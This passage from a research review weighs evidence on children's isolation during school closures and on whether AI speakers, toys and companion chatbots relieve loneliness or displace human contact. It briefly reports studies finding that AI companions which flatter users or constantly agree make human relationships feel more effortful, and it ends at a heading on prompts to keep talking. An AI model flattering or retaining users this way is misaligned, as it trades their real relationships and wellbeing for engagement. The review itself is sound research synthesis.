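The smart speaker in Xu's experiments had a limited set of replies, while current voice chatbots can hold an open conversation. That may close part of the gap, but an experiment with a newer system suggests that some will remain. As Xu and He describe it, Li and colleagues (2024) had children aged four to eight make up stories with either a person or a generative AI program. The program misunderstood the children more often than the person did, and the children were less likely to correct it. Many went along with its misinterpretation.

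Correcting a misunderstanding is useful practice because the child has to notice what the listener got wrong and find another way to say it. Better speech recognition would reduce misunderstandings, but it would not give children more practice at correcting them. Children in Li's experiment were more willing to try when they saw the AI as similar to themselves, so a more humanlike voice or character might help. It might also lead children to spend less time with people.

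However, there is some evidence that AI can get children talking in a short, structured interview. In *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children*, researchers interviewed children about a staged event they had watched. Children talked more and gave more detail when a language model, rather than a person, supplied the opening rapport-building questions, and they liked both interviewers equally. But when the model wrote the questions about the event itself, it asked fewer open-ended ones than trained human interviewers did. Conversations led by the child would be harder for AI than these structured interviews.

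### Shared attention and faces

The pandemic evidence of communication problems is most consistent for babies. The main reason to doubt that voice-only AI could do much for them is that they can't ask it questions. A smart speaker can tell an older child what a bus is if she asks, but a one-year-old points or stares at the bus, and a parent notices.

Machines with bodies or cameras can do more. In the animal-naming experiment, preschoolers used the robot's gaze and posture to work out which animal it meant, as they did with a person. Following the child's gaze is harder for a machine, though it is now possible in limited settings. *Gaze-Informed Proactive AI Assistance for Children's Picture Exploration* (2026) describes a system that detects where a child is looking in a picture book and offers guidance without waiting for a question. The system got children to explore more of each picture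 by redirecting their attention, whereas the father in the bus example named what his daughter was already looking at.

None of these experiments tested whether children got better at reading faces. A smart speaker has no face, and misreading a toy's fixed smile has no social consequences. The children whom Scott and colleagues tested had fallen behind in working out what others think. AI might help with that by telling stories about characters who hold mistaken beliefs and asking children what those characters will do next. The reading experiments make this plausible, but they measured whether children understood the story, which is easier than understanding a real playmate.

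### When children choose between a parent and ChatGPT

Some children already seem willing to ask AI about other people. *Mum or the Machine* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim Astor and colleagues at Uppsala University with 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. Each child had a phone connected to a parent in a nearby room and a tablet running ChatGPT's voice mode. For each of 21 questions, the child chose whether the parent or ChatGPT would answer.

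Seven questions were about facts, such as the distance to the moon. Seven were about the child's own life, such as their first word. The other seven were about understanding people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing. The table converts the published preference scores into the average number of times children chose ChatGPT.

| Type of question | Six-year-olds chose ChatGPT | Eight-year-olds chose ChatGPT |
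|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4.6 of 7 | 4.5 of 7 |
| Understanding other people | 4.9 of 7 | 4.9 of 7 |
| The child's own life | 2.2 of 7 | 1.4 of 7 |

Children mostly took questions about other people to the AI, much as they did questions about the moon. One child explained the choice by saying, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." Yet 82 per cent of the children said the AI could make mistakes.

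The parents were available and willing to answer, so each choice of ChatGPT replaced a short exchange with a parent. The set-up probably exaggerated this preference, because the children had just spent about five minutes chatting with ChatGPT and watching a demonstration, and the novelty may have appealed to them. All of the children came from one Swedish university city, and nobody asked them to explain their choices.

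The experiment also measured only whom children asked, not whether the answers helped them understand people. A classmate may keep staring because of a quarrel last week that a parent has heard about but ChatGPT has no information about. During a lockdown, a general answer might be better than none for a child wondering about a friend's silence. But if a parent who knows the friend is in the next room, a child who asks ChatGPT instead misses out on what that parent knows.

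### AI toys and lasting habits

Unlike a chatbot, an AI toy has a body that a child can hug or put to bed. Shah and Murphy-Reuter watched two children, aged five and six, return to one throughout the day. Days later, one of them mentioned something the toy had taught her. This is one family's experience, and research on the subject is scarce. Boston Children's Hospital's Digital Wellness Lab reviewed more than 30 policy and research documents on children and AI published between 2020 and 2025, and only about 5 per cent of the research dealt with relationships and attachment.

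Studies of voice assistants and robots offer some indirect evidence. Xu and He describe one in which children aged five to ten learned to say "Bungo" to make a slow-talking AI speed up. Researchers then secretly asked the children's parents to talk slowly, and at least half of the children said "Bungo" to them too. Just over half of the parents reported that their child kept using the word at home. The word was silly and the children may have been joking, but the result suggests that ways of talking to a machine can carry over to people.

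Children's social interest in a machine may also fade. In a two-month study of a robot, primary school pupils asked it many personal questions at first and fewer later. Children who used a generative AI program likewise moved from questions such as "Do you go to school?" to requests for information and help. If AI toys follow the same pattern, a toy that feels like a friend at the start of a lockdown may no longer feel like one by the tenth week.

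AI could also help young children by getting their parents to talk with them more. Xu and He describe a system that used cameras and speech recognition to detect what a child aged one to three was attending to, then suggested remarks the parent could make about it. Parents made 38 per cent more remarks that responded to their child's attention than they did with printed suggestion cards. The system needed three cameras and recognised only a fixed set of objects, so it was far from ready for ordinary homes. But in a lockdown, most toddlers would have a parent nearby who knows them well, and often they would mainly lack that parent's attention.

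## Isolation and loneliness among school-age children and teenagers

Most toddlers in lockdown still had the parents they depended on, but older children were cut off from friends and classmates, whom parents can't easily replace. When a ten-year-old argues with her father about whether a ball was out, he can let her win or settle the matter himself, and he won't leave over it. A friend can go home, so she has to persuade him, give way or compromise if she wants to keep playing. Friends also offer belonging that a child has to earn, and a fairer comparison. For example, she learns more about how fast she is by racing her classmates than by racing her mother.

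### Why teenagers may need their peers more

Early in the pandemic, Orben, Tomova and Blakemore (2020) argued in *The effects of social deprivation on adolescent social development and mental health* that losing contact with peers might do particular harm to adolescents, whom they defined as people aged 10 to 24. They described adolescence as a sensitive period, when experience has an unusually strong effect on development. Adolescents spend more time with peers than with family, and they react more strongly to acceptance and rejection than children or adults do. Their friendships are often unstable and one-sided at first, and become more mutual as adolescents get better at seeing other people's points of view. The brain areas involved in understanding others also keep developing throughout these years, partly in response to experience.

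The evidence that isolation causes lasting harm comes mostly from rodents. A single day alone can make adolescent rodents more anxious and more eager for company. Returning them to other animals relieves the anxiety, but some effects last, such as higher alcohol intake. Adolescent rodents housed only with an adult showed less of the normal pruning of connections in the front of the brain, so adult company did not fully replace peers. Rodents raised with peers genetically modified to interact less became more aggressive, which suggests that the quality of company matters too.

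Orben and colleagues warned that most of these experiments used male animals, and that isolation in a cage is more extreme than lockdown with a family and a phone. They also thought online contact might protect teenagers from some of the harm. But if adolescence is a sensitive period for contact with peers, closures should have hurt teenagers more than younger children.

### Depression, anxiety and loneliness

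The most alarming figures come from surveys that questioned children only once. According to The Hospitalist, Racine and colleagues pooled 29 studies of 80,879 young people and found that one in four had high levels of depression symptoms and one in five had high levels of anxiety symptoms, double the pre-pandemic estimates. A later meta-analysis by Alizadeh and colleagues, described in *Bullying victimization and mental health before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found similar rates of 23 per cent for depression and 26 per cent for anxiety. These figures count children who scored above a cut-off on a questionnaire, not children who were diagnosed.

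*Scoping review* points out that one-off surveys can overstate the pandemic's effect because they can't separate problems that began during it from those children already had. Many early surveys also relied on volunteers, and worried families may have been more likely to take part.

Studies that took measurements both before and during the pandemic found milder changes. Newlove-Delgado, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Annual Research Review*, found 51 such studies, most of which followed the same children over time. Some measures got slightly worse, but there was no clear overall pattern, and the reviewers rated only four studies as high quality. Madigan and colleagues pooled only studies that followed the same children and found that anxiety rose slightly and depression rose more, especially among girls. Both increases were significant.

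Even studies that follow the same children may overstate the pandemic's effect, because depression becomes more common during the teenage years. One group of Canadian pupils in the 2022 review was about 14 at the first measurement and three and a half years older at the second. Some of them would probably have become more depressed even without a pandemic.

The timing of children's symptoms is some evidence that the pandemic contributed to them. In several studies reviewed in *Mental health and quality of life in children and adolescents*, anxiety peaked during lockdowns or when infection rates were high. But restrictions usually tightened as infections rose, so the timing does not show whether children were reacting to isolation or to the disease.

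Loneliness probably increased too. *Increased threat learning after social isolation in human adolescents* (Towner, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that it rose during the pandemic in many places and groups. It also cites a meta-analysis of 345 studies that found loneliness among young adults had been growing since the late 1970s, and research that found similar trends among teenagers. Some of the increase would therefore probably have happened without the pandemic, as with American reading scores. The 2022 review gives no estimate for loneliness because it covered only symptoms of recognised disorders.

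Even less evidence exists on the social skills of school-age children. Several studies in the review used the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, which includes an item on whether a child often fights with or bullies other children. The questionnaire can detect trouble with peers, but a child who hardly meets anyone during lockdown has few chances to fight, and so could score well while missing a year of practice at settling arguments.

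### What happened when schools reopened

German states all closed their schools between 16 and 18 March 2020 but reopened them one grade at a time, 4.7 to 13 weeks later. *The youth mental health crisis* (Felfe, Saurer and colleagues, 2023) used these differences in closure length to separate the effect of closed schools from that of the pandemic as a whole. It matched the reopening dates to a survey of 907 pupils aged 11 to 17, conducted in late May and early June.

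Suppose ninth-graders in one state went back to school after five weeks and seventh-graders after nine, while in another state both grades went back after nine. If seventh-graders are further behind ninth-graders in wellbeing in the first state than in the second, their extra four weeks at home are the likely cause. Both grades in the first state lived through the same outbreak under the same rules, and the second state shows how much the two grades differ when they go back at the same time.

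Each extra week of school closure lowered pupils' quality of life by 0.107 SD, on a scale based on ten questions such as whether they had felt fit and well in the past week. Depressive symptoms rose by 0.079 SD a week, and anxiety did not change. The average pupil was out of school for four weeks longer than the first pupils to return, which implies a fall in quality of life of about 0.43 SD. The weekly figure can't apply to long closures, because after 20 weeks it would imply a fall of more than 2 SD. Felfe and colleagues note that many pupils may have adjusted.

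Quality of life was 0.82 SD lower in the 2020 survey than in one from 2015 to 2017. Closures could account for anywhere from 31 per cent of the fall to all of it, within the study's margin of error. The estimate of the total fall is less reliable than those of the weekly effects, because pupils answered the earlier survey in person and the later one online.

Much of the harm in Germany seems to have come from conditions at home. Each extra week of closure worsened parents' ratings of how well the family got on by 0.14 SD, and pupils with little living space suffered most. Calls about family problems to the country's largest children's helpline rose sharply after schools closed. These calls began to fall among pupils who went back early once schools started to reopen, but kept rising until mid-July among those who went back later. Calls about problems with friends fell. For some pupils, school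 got them out of the house as well as letting them see friends, and more company on a screen would not have given them more space.

California's schools also reopened at different times. Ozluk and colleagues followed the insurance records of 185,735 children aged 5 to 18 from March 2020 to June 2021, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *School reopening during COVID-19 pandemic associated with improvement in children’s mental health* (2025). By the ninth month after a school reopened, its pupils were 43 per cent less likely to have a mental health diagnosis in a given month.

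Diagnoses rose from 2.8 per cent of children during the shutdown to 3.5 per cent in the reopening period, as Ozluk explained to Dolan (2025) in *Scientists published a groundbreaking study on school re-openings*. Some news reports gave the impression that they fell by 43 per cent. The researchers estimate that reopening slowed the increase, making a child's monthly chance of a diagnosis 1.2 percentage points lower than if the school had stayed closed, and 1.2 is 43 per cent of 2.8.

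The Californian comparison removes the effect of statewide changes such as the vaccine rollout. It may not remove the effect of local changes, because sports clubs and parties probably returned in many districts at about the same time as in-person lessons. On the other hand, school staff often prompt families to seek help, so reopening could have increased diagnoses. Diagnoses still fell in relative terms, which makes a real benefit more likely. The children all had private insurance, and poorer children may have gained more from going back to school.

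The two studies found different groups to be most affected. In Germany, each extra week of school closure lowered quality of life by 0.205 SD among 11-year-olds, and the effect faded by mid-adolescence. Boys did worse than girls. In California, girls and 14- to 18-year-olds benefited most from reopening. Only the Californian result supports the idea that teenagers are especially sensitive to losing contact with their peers.

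The length of the closures may explain the difference. The German survey covered the first ten weeks, when older pupils could keep up with friends by phone and younger ones may have depended more on a strained family. The Californian records cover 15 months, long enough for friendships to weaken and for doctors to diagnose depression. The studies also measured different things, so they do not show which age group needs the most help.

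### Children who did better at home

Staying at home protected some children from pupils who bullied them. *Bullying victimization and mental health before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that bullying fell during the pandemic and later rose again. School closures may have been a relief for children who were bullied every day. Orben and colleagues note that children bullied in person are also more likely to be bullied online, so the relief was probably incomplete.

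In Sweden, upper-secondary pupils switched to remote lessons at the start of the pandemic while younger pupils stayed in school. Demand for mental health care fell among the older pupils, according to a study that Felfe and colleagues cite. Either these teenagers felt better away from school, or fewer adults noticed when they felt worse.

*Mental Health of Children With Special Educational Needs* (Tso, Leung and colleagues, 2023) compared 456 Hong Kong children during closures with 519 after schools reopened. Preschoolers had fewer emotional and behavioural difficulties after reopening, but school-age children and teenagers had more. The two groups were made up of different children, so other differences between them may have affected the results. Still, the result suggests that going back was hard for some pupils with special needs, perhaps because of noise, crowds or lost routines. A socially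 anxious child might also feel calmer at home, although avoiding classmates for months could make it harder to face them again.

Average results can hide these children. If closure lowers wellbeing by 0.2 SD for 80 pupils and raises it by 0.3 SD for 20, the average falls by only 0.1 SD. That figure understates the harm to most pupils and misses the benefit to the rest. *The Impact of COVID-19 School Learning Modality on Child Mental Health* describes the same two opposing effects of remote lessons, which could damage mental health by reducing support or improve it by reducing exposure to harm at school. In *Changes in Child and Youth Mental Health*, Felix and Green (2025) reviewed research on the return to school around the world and also found that results varied with the children's age and the aspect of mental health measured.

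### Teenagers alone in a room

Children in lockdown lost many things at once, so pandemic data can't show how much online contact made up for missing friends. Tomova, Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning*, tested this directly with 40 teenagers aged 16 to 19. Each spent up to four hours alone in a room at the University of Cambridge on two days. The room had an armchair, snacks, puzzles, books and a roof window through which they couldn't see anyone.

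The teenagers handed over their phones and laptops on one of the days, and on the other they kept their devices and could contact anyone they liked. About half had the day without devices first. The researchers asked them every hour how lonely, bored and cheerful they felt. The table shows how much their answers changed over the first three hours, in standard deviations.

| Feeling | Completely alone | Alone with phone or laptop |
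|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +1.04 | +0.63 |
| Boredom | +1.45 | +0.65 |
| Positive mood | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| Negative mood | no clear change | no clear change |

Loneliness rose about 40 per cent less when the teenagers had their devices, and boredom rose less than half as much, but positive mood fell by the same amount either way. With their devices, they spent an average of 47 per cent of the session in contact with other people, mostly friends. Nearly all of them sent messages, but only three made voice calls and two made video calls, so the experiment shows more about texting than about seeing or hearing a friend. Some of the relief may also have come from videos or games.

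The teenagers then did a task in which they could press a button rapidly to win points and see pictures of landscapes or of people enjoying themselves together. After complete isolation, they decided whether to make the effort faster than on a normal day or after isolation with their devices. The difference between the two isolation days was clearest when the reward was a larger set of social pictures. Those who had felt much lonelier without their devices also showed the biggest difference in speed for social rewards. Tomova and colleagues interpret faster decisions as a stronger drive for rewards, which online contact seems to have partly satisfied.

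Online contact did not significantly reduce the effect of isolation on how the teenagers learned about threats. Towner and colleagues showed them two coloured shapes, one of which was sometimes followed by a screech of metal. After isolation, with or without their devices, the teenagers found that shape more unpleasant and more worrying than they had on a normal day. They did not feel more anxious in general, so isolation seems to have made them more wary of a specific threat.

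Towner and colleagues suggest that boredom may have hidden a benefit of online contact. Teenagers who felt lonelier without their devices learned the threat more strongly, but those who felt more bored learned it less, perhaps because they paid less attention. With only 40 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. Comparisons with the normal day are weaker than those between the two isolation days because the normal day always came first, although the researchers found no sign that session order affected the results.

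The teenagers in the experiment had friends, did not live alone and had no diagnosed mental health disorder. They also knew they would be free within hours. Lockdown lasted far longer, but most children had family around them. The experiment is good evidence that messaging friends can relieve loneliness for a few hours, but much weaker evidence that it would help a lonely 12-year-old in the third month of a school closure.

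### Losing the adults who notice abuse

Teachers see most children five days a week, away from their parents, and can notice a new bruise or a child who always arrives hungry. Over two months early in the pandemic, Florida received about 15,000 (27 per cent) fewer reports of suspected maltreatment than expected. *Suffering in Silence* (Baron, Goldstein and Wallace, 2020) used data on school staffing and spending to show that school closures caused most of the shortfall.

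A fall in abuse reports could mean that less abuse happened or that fewer adults noticed it, but several findings suggest that adults were missing cases. *The Utility of Administrative Data in Understanding the COVID-19 Pandemic’s Impact* notes that reports also fall during ordinary school holidays. The share of child-protection medical referrals that came from schools roughly halved during the pandemic, as *The Impact of School Closures on Learning and Mental Health of Children* reports, while domestic violence rose in most of the world.

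*Teachers are critical to detecting and reporting child maltreatment* (2022) describes a study that found that time in school leads to reports of cases nobody would otherwise have discovered. The study estimated that closures led to at least 5,500 fewer reports. This minimum is far below the estimate for Florida alone, so the number of missed cases is very uncertain.

It is also unclear how much abuse itself increased. In a review by Huang and colleagues, 13 studies found more maltreatment during the pandemic and eight found less. According to *Child maltreatment during the COVID-19 pandemic*, many of the studies that found less used official records, which closures had made less complete.

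In *Child Maltreatment During School and Childcare Closure Due to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Vermeulen, Alink and van Berkel (2022) asked 444 Dutch teachers and childcare workers about the children they knew, rather than using official records. They estimated that 14 in every 1,000 children suffered maltreatment during the three months of the first lockdown. Emotional neglect was three times as common as in normal times, but other kinds of maltreatment showed no significant change. Emotional neglect included educational neglect and witnessing domestic violence, and some of the educational neglect may have been parents failing to cope with home lessons. The teachers and carers had also lost much of their contact with the children, so they could easily have missed new cases. Most of the cases they reported were in families that had problems before lockdown.

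At school, an adult can notice signs of abuse without the child saying anything. A teacher can notice much less in a video lesson, where the child may have the camera off and the person she is afraid of may be in the room. The German helpline's volunteers answered a growing number of calls about trouble at home, which shows that remote contact can still help children who ask for it. But a seven-year-old may not know that she is being abused, and a teenager may have nowhere private to make a call.

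### What human contact through a screen could replace

Screens worked best for keeping in touch with existing friends. In a survey that Orben and colleagues cite, 81 per cent of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends. Messaging people directly tends to improve wellbeing and help maintain relationships, whereas scrolling through other people's posts does not and may cause envy. Teenagers can compare themselves with their peers online, but they often see a flattering selection of photos rather than a classmate having an ordinary day. There is also some evidence that online contact helps most when a child already has strong friendships offline. A pupil who has to stay at home just after moving to a new school may have nobody to message.

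The amount of contact teenagers have is a poor guide to how much they benefit from it. Secondary pupils in England seem to have kept up their socialising time by going online. German pupils of similar age probably had similar technology, yet their wellbeing fell with each week out of school. The countries and measures differ, but together with the Cambridge experiment, these findings suggest that online contact replaced only part of what teenagers got from seeing each other in person.

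Regular conversation with an attentive person may do more for young people's wellbeing than texting. Video tutoring improved Italian pupils' wellbeing in 2020, when tutors spoke to the same child week after week. In the Cambridge experiment, teenagers mostly sent messages for a few hours, and having devices did not protect their positive mood. The tutoring trial is therefore a better guide to what a committed person can offer through a screen during a long closure, and it sets a high standard for a chatbot.

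Practice at conflict is the hardest of these benefits to judge, because none of these studies tested whether children learned to argue and make up online as well as they would have in a playground. Friends can fall out in a group chat, but they can also easily mute each other or leave messages unanswered, while pupils who share a desk have to face each other the next morning.

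## What AI companions do to loneliness and human contact

In 2020, a screen could relieve a child's loneliness only if someone was at the other end. An AI companion is available at any hour, even to a child with nobody to message. Researchers disagree about whether AI companions reduce or increase loneliness, and nearly all of their trials have studied adults.

### Two hypotheses about a lockdown

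The gap-filling hypothesis is that people turn to an AI companion because they lack company, and it provides some of what they're missing. According to the displacement hypothesis, people become lonelier because they give the companion time and attention they would otherwise give to other people. Researchers first applied these ideas to the internet and social media, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes versions of both.

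If AI companions provide contact that children lack, they should help more in a lockdown than in an ordinary school term, especially children with no siblings and no friends to call. If they replace time with other people, they should do less harm in a lockdown, because children already can't meet their friends in person. Some harm would remain, though, because a child could still talk to the chatbot instead of calling a friend or playing with a sibling, and each lost conversation may matter more when the child sees three people a day instead of 15.

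An AI companion may also displace human contact without taking up much of a child's time. A companion that never gets bored or disagrees could make friends seem like hard work, and this could happen as easily in lockdown as at any other time.

Both hypotheses could be true of different people. The most useful evidence for a lockdown would come from people who already have little human contact.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

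Short experiments give the best support for the idea that AI companions can fill gaps in human contact. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) asked adults, aged 41 on average, to spend 15 minutes on one of several activities, and measured their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

| Activity | People | Change in loneliness |
|---|---|---|
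| Texting with a stranger | 46 | −7.1 |
| Texting with a chatbot | 54 | −6.8 |
| Texting with a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | −9.9 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | −3.1 (possibly chance) |
| Sitting alone without a device | 58 | +4.9 |

Compared with sitting alone, texting with a stranger reduced loneliness by 12.0 points and texting with a chatbot reduced it by 11.7, so the chatbot provided about 97 per cent of the benefit of texting with a person. The groups were small, so the true share could be quite different.

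Sitting alone without a device is also an unpleasant condition to compare a chatbot with. A bored child in lockdown would probably watch videos instead, and the chatbot's advantage over YouTube was less than 4 points.

In a later experiment, 314 adults talked to a more advanced chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness fell by about 6 points, on average, during a chat. But loneliness also declined over the week among 362 people who only answered a daily survey, so the relief seems to have come within each chat instead of building up. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a version of the chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic reduced loneliness only slightly.

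### Two weeks with a chatbot or a fellow student

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, made the same comparison over a longer period, with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, some students texted with a randomly chosen fellow student and others with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

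The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among students who texted with each other, and by about 2 per cent both among those who used the chatbot Sam and among those who wrote a sentence in a journal. If journal writing is treated as equivalent to doing nothing, Sam provided none of the benefit of texting with a fellow student.

The results most likely differ so much because of timing. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt right after chatting, while Li compared loneliness at the start and end of two weeks. Sam did help in the moment, since students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing in the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

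A fellow student can also become a friend, and UBC News reports that students paired with another person were the most likely to continue after the trial ended. Li attributes the difference in loneliness to people's need to give support as well as receive it. Sam's messages showed more empathy than the students' messages, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person.

Because closures last for months, the two-week result is a better guide to a lockdown than the 15-minute one. It also suggests a cheap alternative, which is for schools to pair up pupils and ask them to message each other every day. For children who have a phone, a companion would be worth offering only if it worked better than that.

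### Trials that measured human contact

The largest trial found that asking adults to chat with AI made them lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and led them to eat more dinners alone. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, randomly asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Those asked to chat also spent less time with friends and family, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, although they found their AI conversations pleasant.

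With 12,365 participants, the trial could detect very small effects. In their registered plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers expected a somewhat smaller sample to reveal differences of 0.06 standard deviations, so the harm to a typical person may have been slight. Many participants had presumably felt no need to confide in a chatbot before the researchers asked them to.

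When people eat dinner alone or miss visits to friends because of an AI companion, it is displacing human contact, and a lockdown would leave less of that contact to displace. But Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might also reinforce grievances or keep people dwelling on their problems. A child stuck at home after a quarrel with her father would be at least as exposed to that as a French adult who could go out. The trial did not separate the two causes, so the harm in lockdown could be smaller or about the same.

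In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American adults who used ChatGPT to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for a single day. The two-week group became 0.10 SD less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3 per cent of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues. If children do the same, an AI tutor could displace human contact too, since a pupil who gets algebra help from software has less reason to ring a classmate.

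This result is tentative, partly because participants knew which group they were in and may have expected a break from AI to do them good. About 26 per cent of the one-day group also dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. Giving up AI had no clear effect on participants' mood or general wellbeing.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, had 981 adults use a chatbot for four weeks. By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less with real people. This fits both the hypothesis that chatbots relieve loneliness and the hypothesis that they displace human contact. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the changes could instead be due to holidays or the season.

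*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared adults who used the companion app Replika for three weeks with others who played word games. The groups did not differ in loneliness or relationships. The Replika users reported a stronger wish to connect with other people after one week and after two. This would be encouraging in normal times, but it might only add to a child's frustration when meeting people is forbidden.

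Some companions may do better over several weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which college students given a companion designed to support wellbeing improved more than those without one. Such a companion is closer than a general chatbot to what a government might offer in a crisis.

### Following users for a year

Longer studies have had to observe people who chose to use companions. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

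Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced human contact explains most of the link between companion use and lower wellbeing. However, they measured contact only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and wellbeing, so people may have lost touch with their friends before turning to chatbots. The effect is also small. On their estimates, someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation higher than another person's would have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of reduced contact.

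Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, used more frequent surveys to test whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. They surveyed 2,149 adults up to four times over a year, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. With a broader measure of social connection, loneliness still predicted chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted loneliness. The evidence that lonely adults seek out companions is therefore stronger than the evidence that companions make them lonelier.

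The same problem affects a study of Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 Replika users, whose ages are unknown. In the year after they first mentioned the app, their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar users, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. The researchers also interviewed 18 companion users. Many had started while grieving or after a relationship broke down, and events like these could explain the distress in the posts.

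One of the Aalto researchers, Talayeh Aledavood, thinks that a companion's constant support makes human relationships seem more demanding, so that "over time, people stop reaching out". Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which similarly found that AI that flatters its users makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. People could keep withdrawing in this way during a lockdown, whatever contact the rules allowed.

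### Whether isolated people benefit more

None of these trials recruited people who were cut off from others. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the trial with Sam, told UBC News that students have many chances to socialise and that companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly people.

A few surveys of adults support that idea. Older people in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, and the difference was larger for those with weaker human connections (*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*). *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between using AI companions and higher wellbeing was strongest among the loneliest adults.

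Character.AI users showed the opposite pattern in an earlier survey of 1,131 users by the same Stanford researchers. Among those with few friends or relatives to confide in, intense use went with lower wellbeing, especially if they mainly wanted companionship. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people who told the chatbots more about sensitive subjects also had lower wellbeing, whereas confiding in another person usually improves it.

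How people use a companion may explain some of this conflict. In Guangzhou, users who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier, and Character.AI may attract people who want an intense relationship with a character. But these surveys all compare different people at a single point in time, and adults with few friends differ from others in many ways besides their lack of company.

A lockdown also isolates sociable children. A popular 12-year-old has friends to go back to and knows how to keep them, so he may be at less risk than a Character.AI user with a small social network. He may also benefit less from a chatbot, because he can message those friends. The child with the most to gain has nobody to message, and studies of adults conflict on whether companions help or harm people like that.

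### What surveys show about children and teenagers

The biggest study of minors surveyed 39,761 pupils in grades 4 to 12 in Ontario, Canada, between May 2025 and March 2026. About 21 per cent had asked an AI chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships. Of these, 57.7 per cent had serious emotional difficulties, compared with 29.2 per cent of other pupils, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. The pupils who had turned to chatbots also felt lonelier than the others and less sure that they mattered to other people.

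The survey questioned each pupil once, so it cannot show whether the distress or the chatbot use came first. About 35 per cent of pupils with serious difficulties had turned to AI for support, compared with 14 per cent of those without. This comparison makes AI use look like a response to distress, whereas comparing distress among users and non-users makes it look like a cause. A third factor, such as bullying, could also lead to both.

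After adjustment for loneliness, background, schoolwork use of AI and pupils' sense of mattering, emotional difficulties were still 26 per cent more common among pupils who used AI for support. Adjusting for loneliness removes a misleading part of this link if lonely pupils seek out chatbots, but it hides some of the harm if chatbots make pupils lonely and loneliness then causes distress. The adjusted figure therefore doesn't show how much distress chatbots cause.

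Studies that follow adolescents over time can help, but they are rare. Nagata and colleagues describe one that surveyed 3,843 adolescents in China, aged 13 on average, at two points. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This suggests that distress came first, as in the study by Folk and Dunn. However, the Chinese study measured dependence on AI in general, so it provides little evidence about a companion that a child has talked to every evening for months.

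*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports on three surveys of the same group of slightly older students in China. Feeling supported by a chatbot in the second survey predicted less loneliness in the third. It also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness. For a pupil returning to a crowded classroom after a long school closure, that anxiety could be the more serious problem.

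Teenagers' accounts suggest that AI companions replace some conversations more than whole friendships. In a survey of American teenagers by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 80 per cent of those who used companions spent more time with real friends than with companions, but 33 per cent had discussed something important with a companion instead of a person (Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions*). Some of them may have had nobody they trusted enough to tell, in which case the companion did not replace a conversation they would otherwise have had.

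Researchers at Arizona State University argue that teenagers learn to handle relationships through difficult conversations with friends, parents and partners. *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (ASU News, 2026) describes their concept of "relational displacement", in which a teenager consults AI instead of having one of these conversations. Their argument rests on developmental theory and discussions with teenagers, not on measured losses of skill. They also accept that AI could help teenagers who are remote, disabled or without access to counselling, and a lockdown would put many more in that position.

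The researchers' next study may provide better evidence. It will follow 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for 18 months and collect data from their phones, according to EducationHQ.

### Constant agreement and prompts to keep talking

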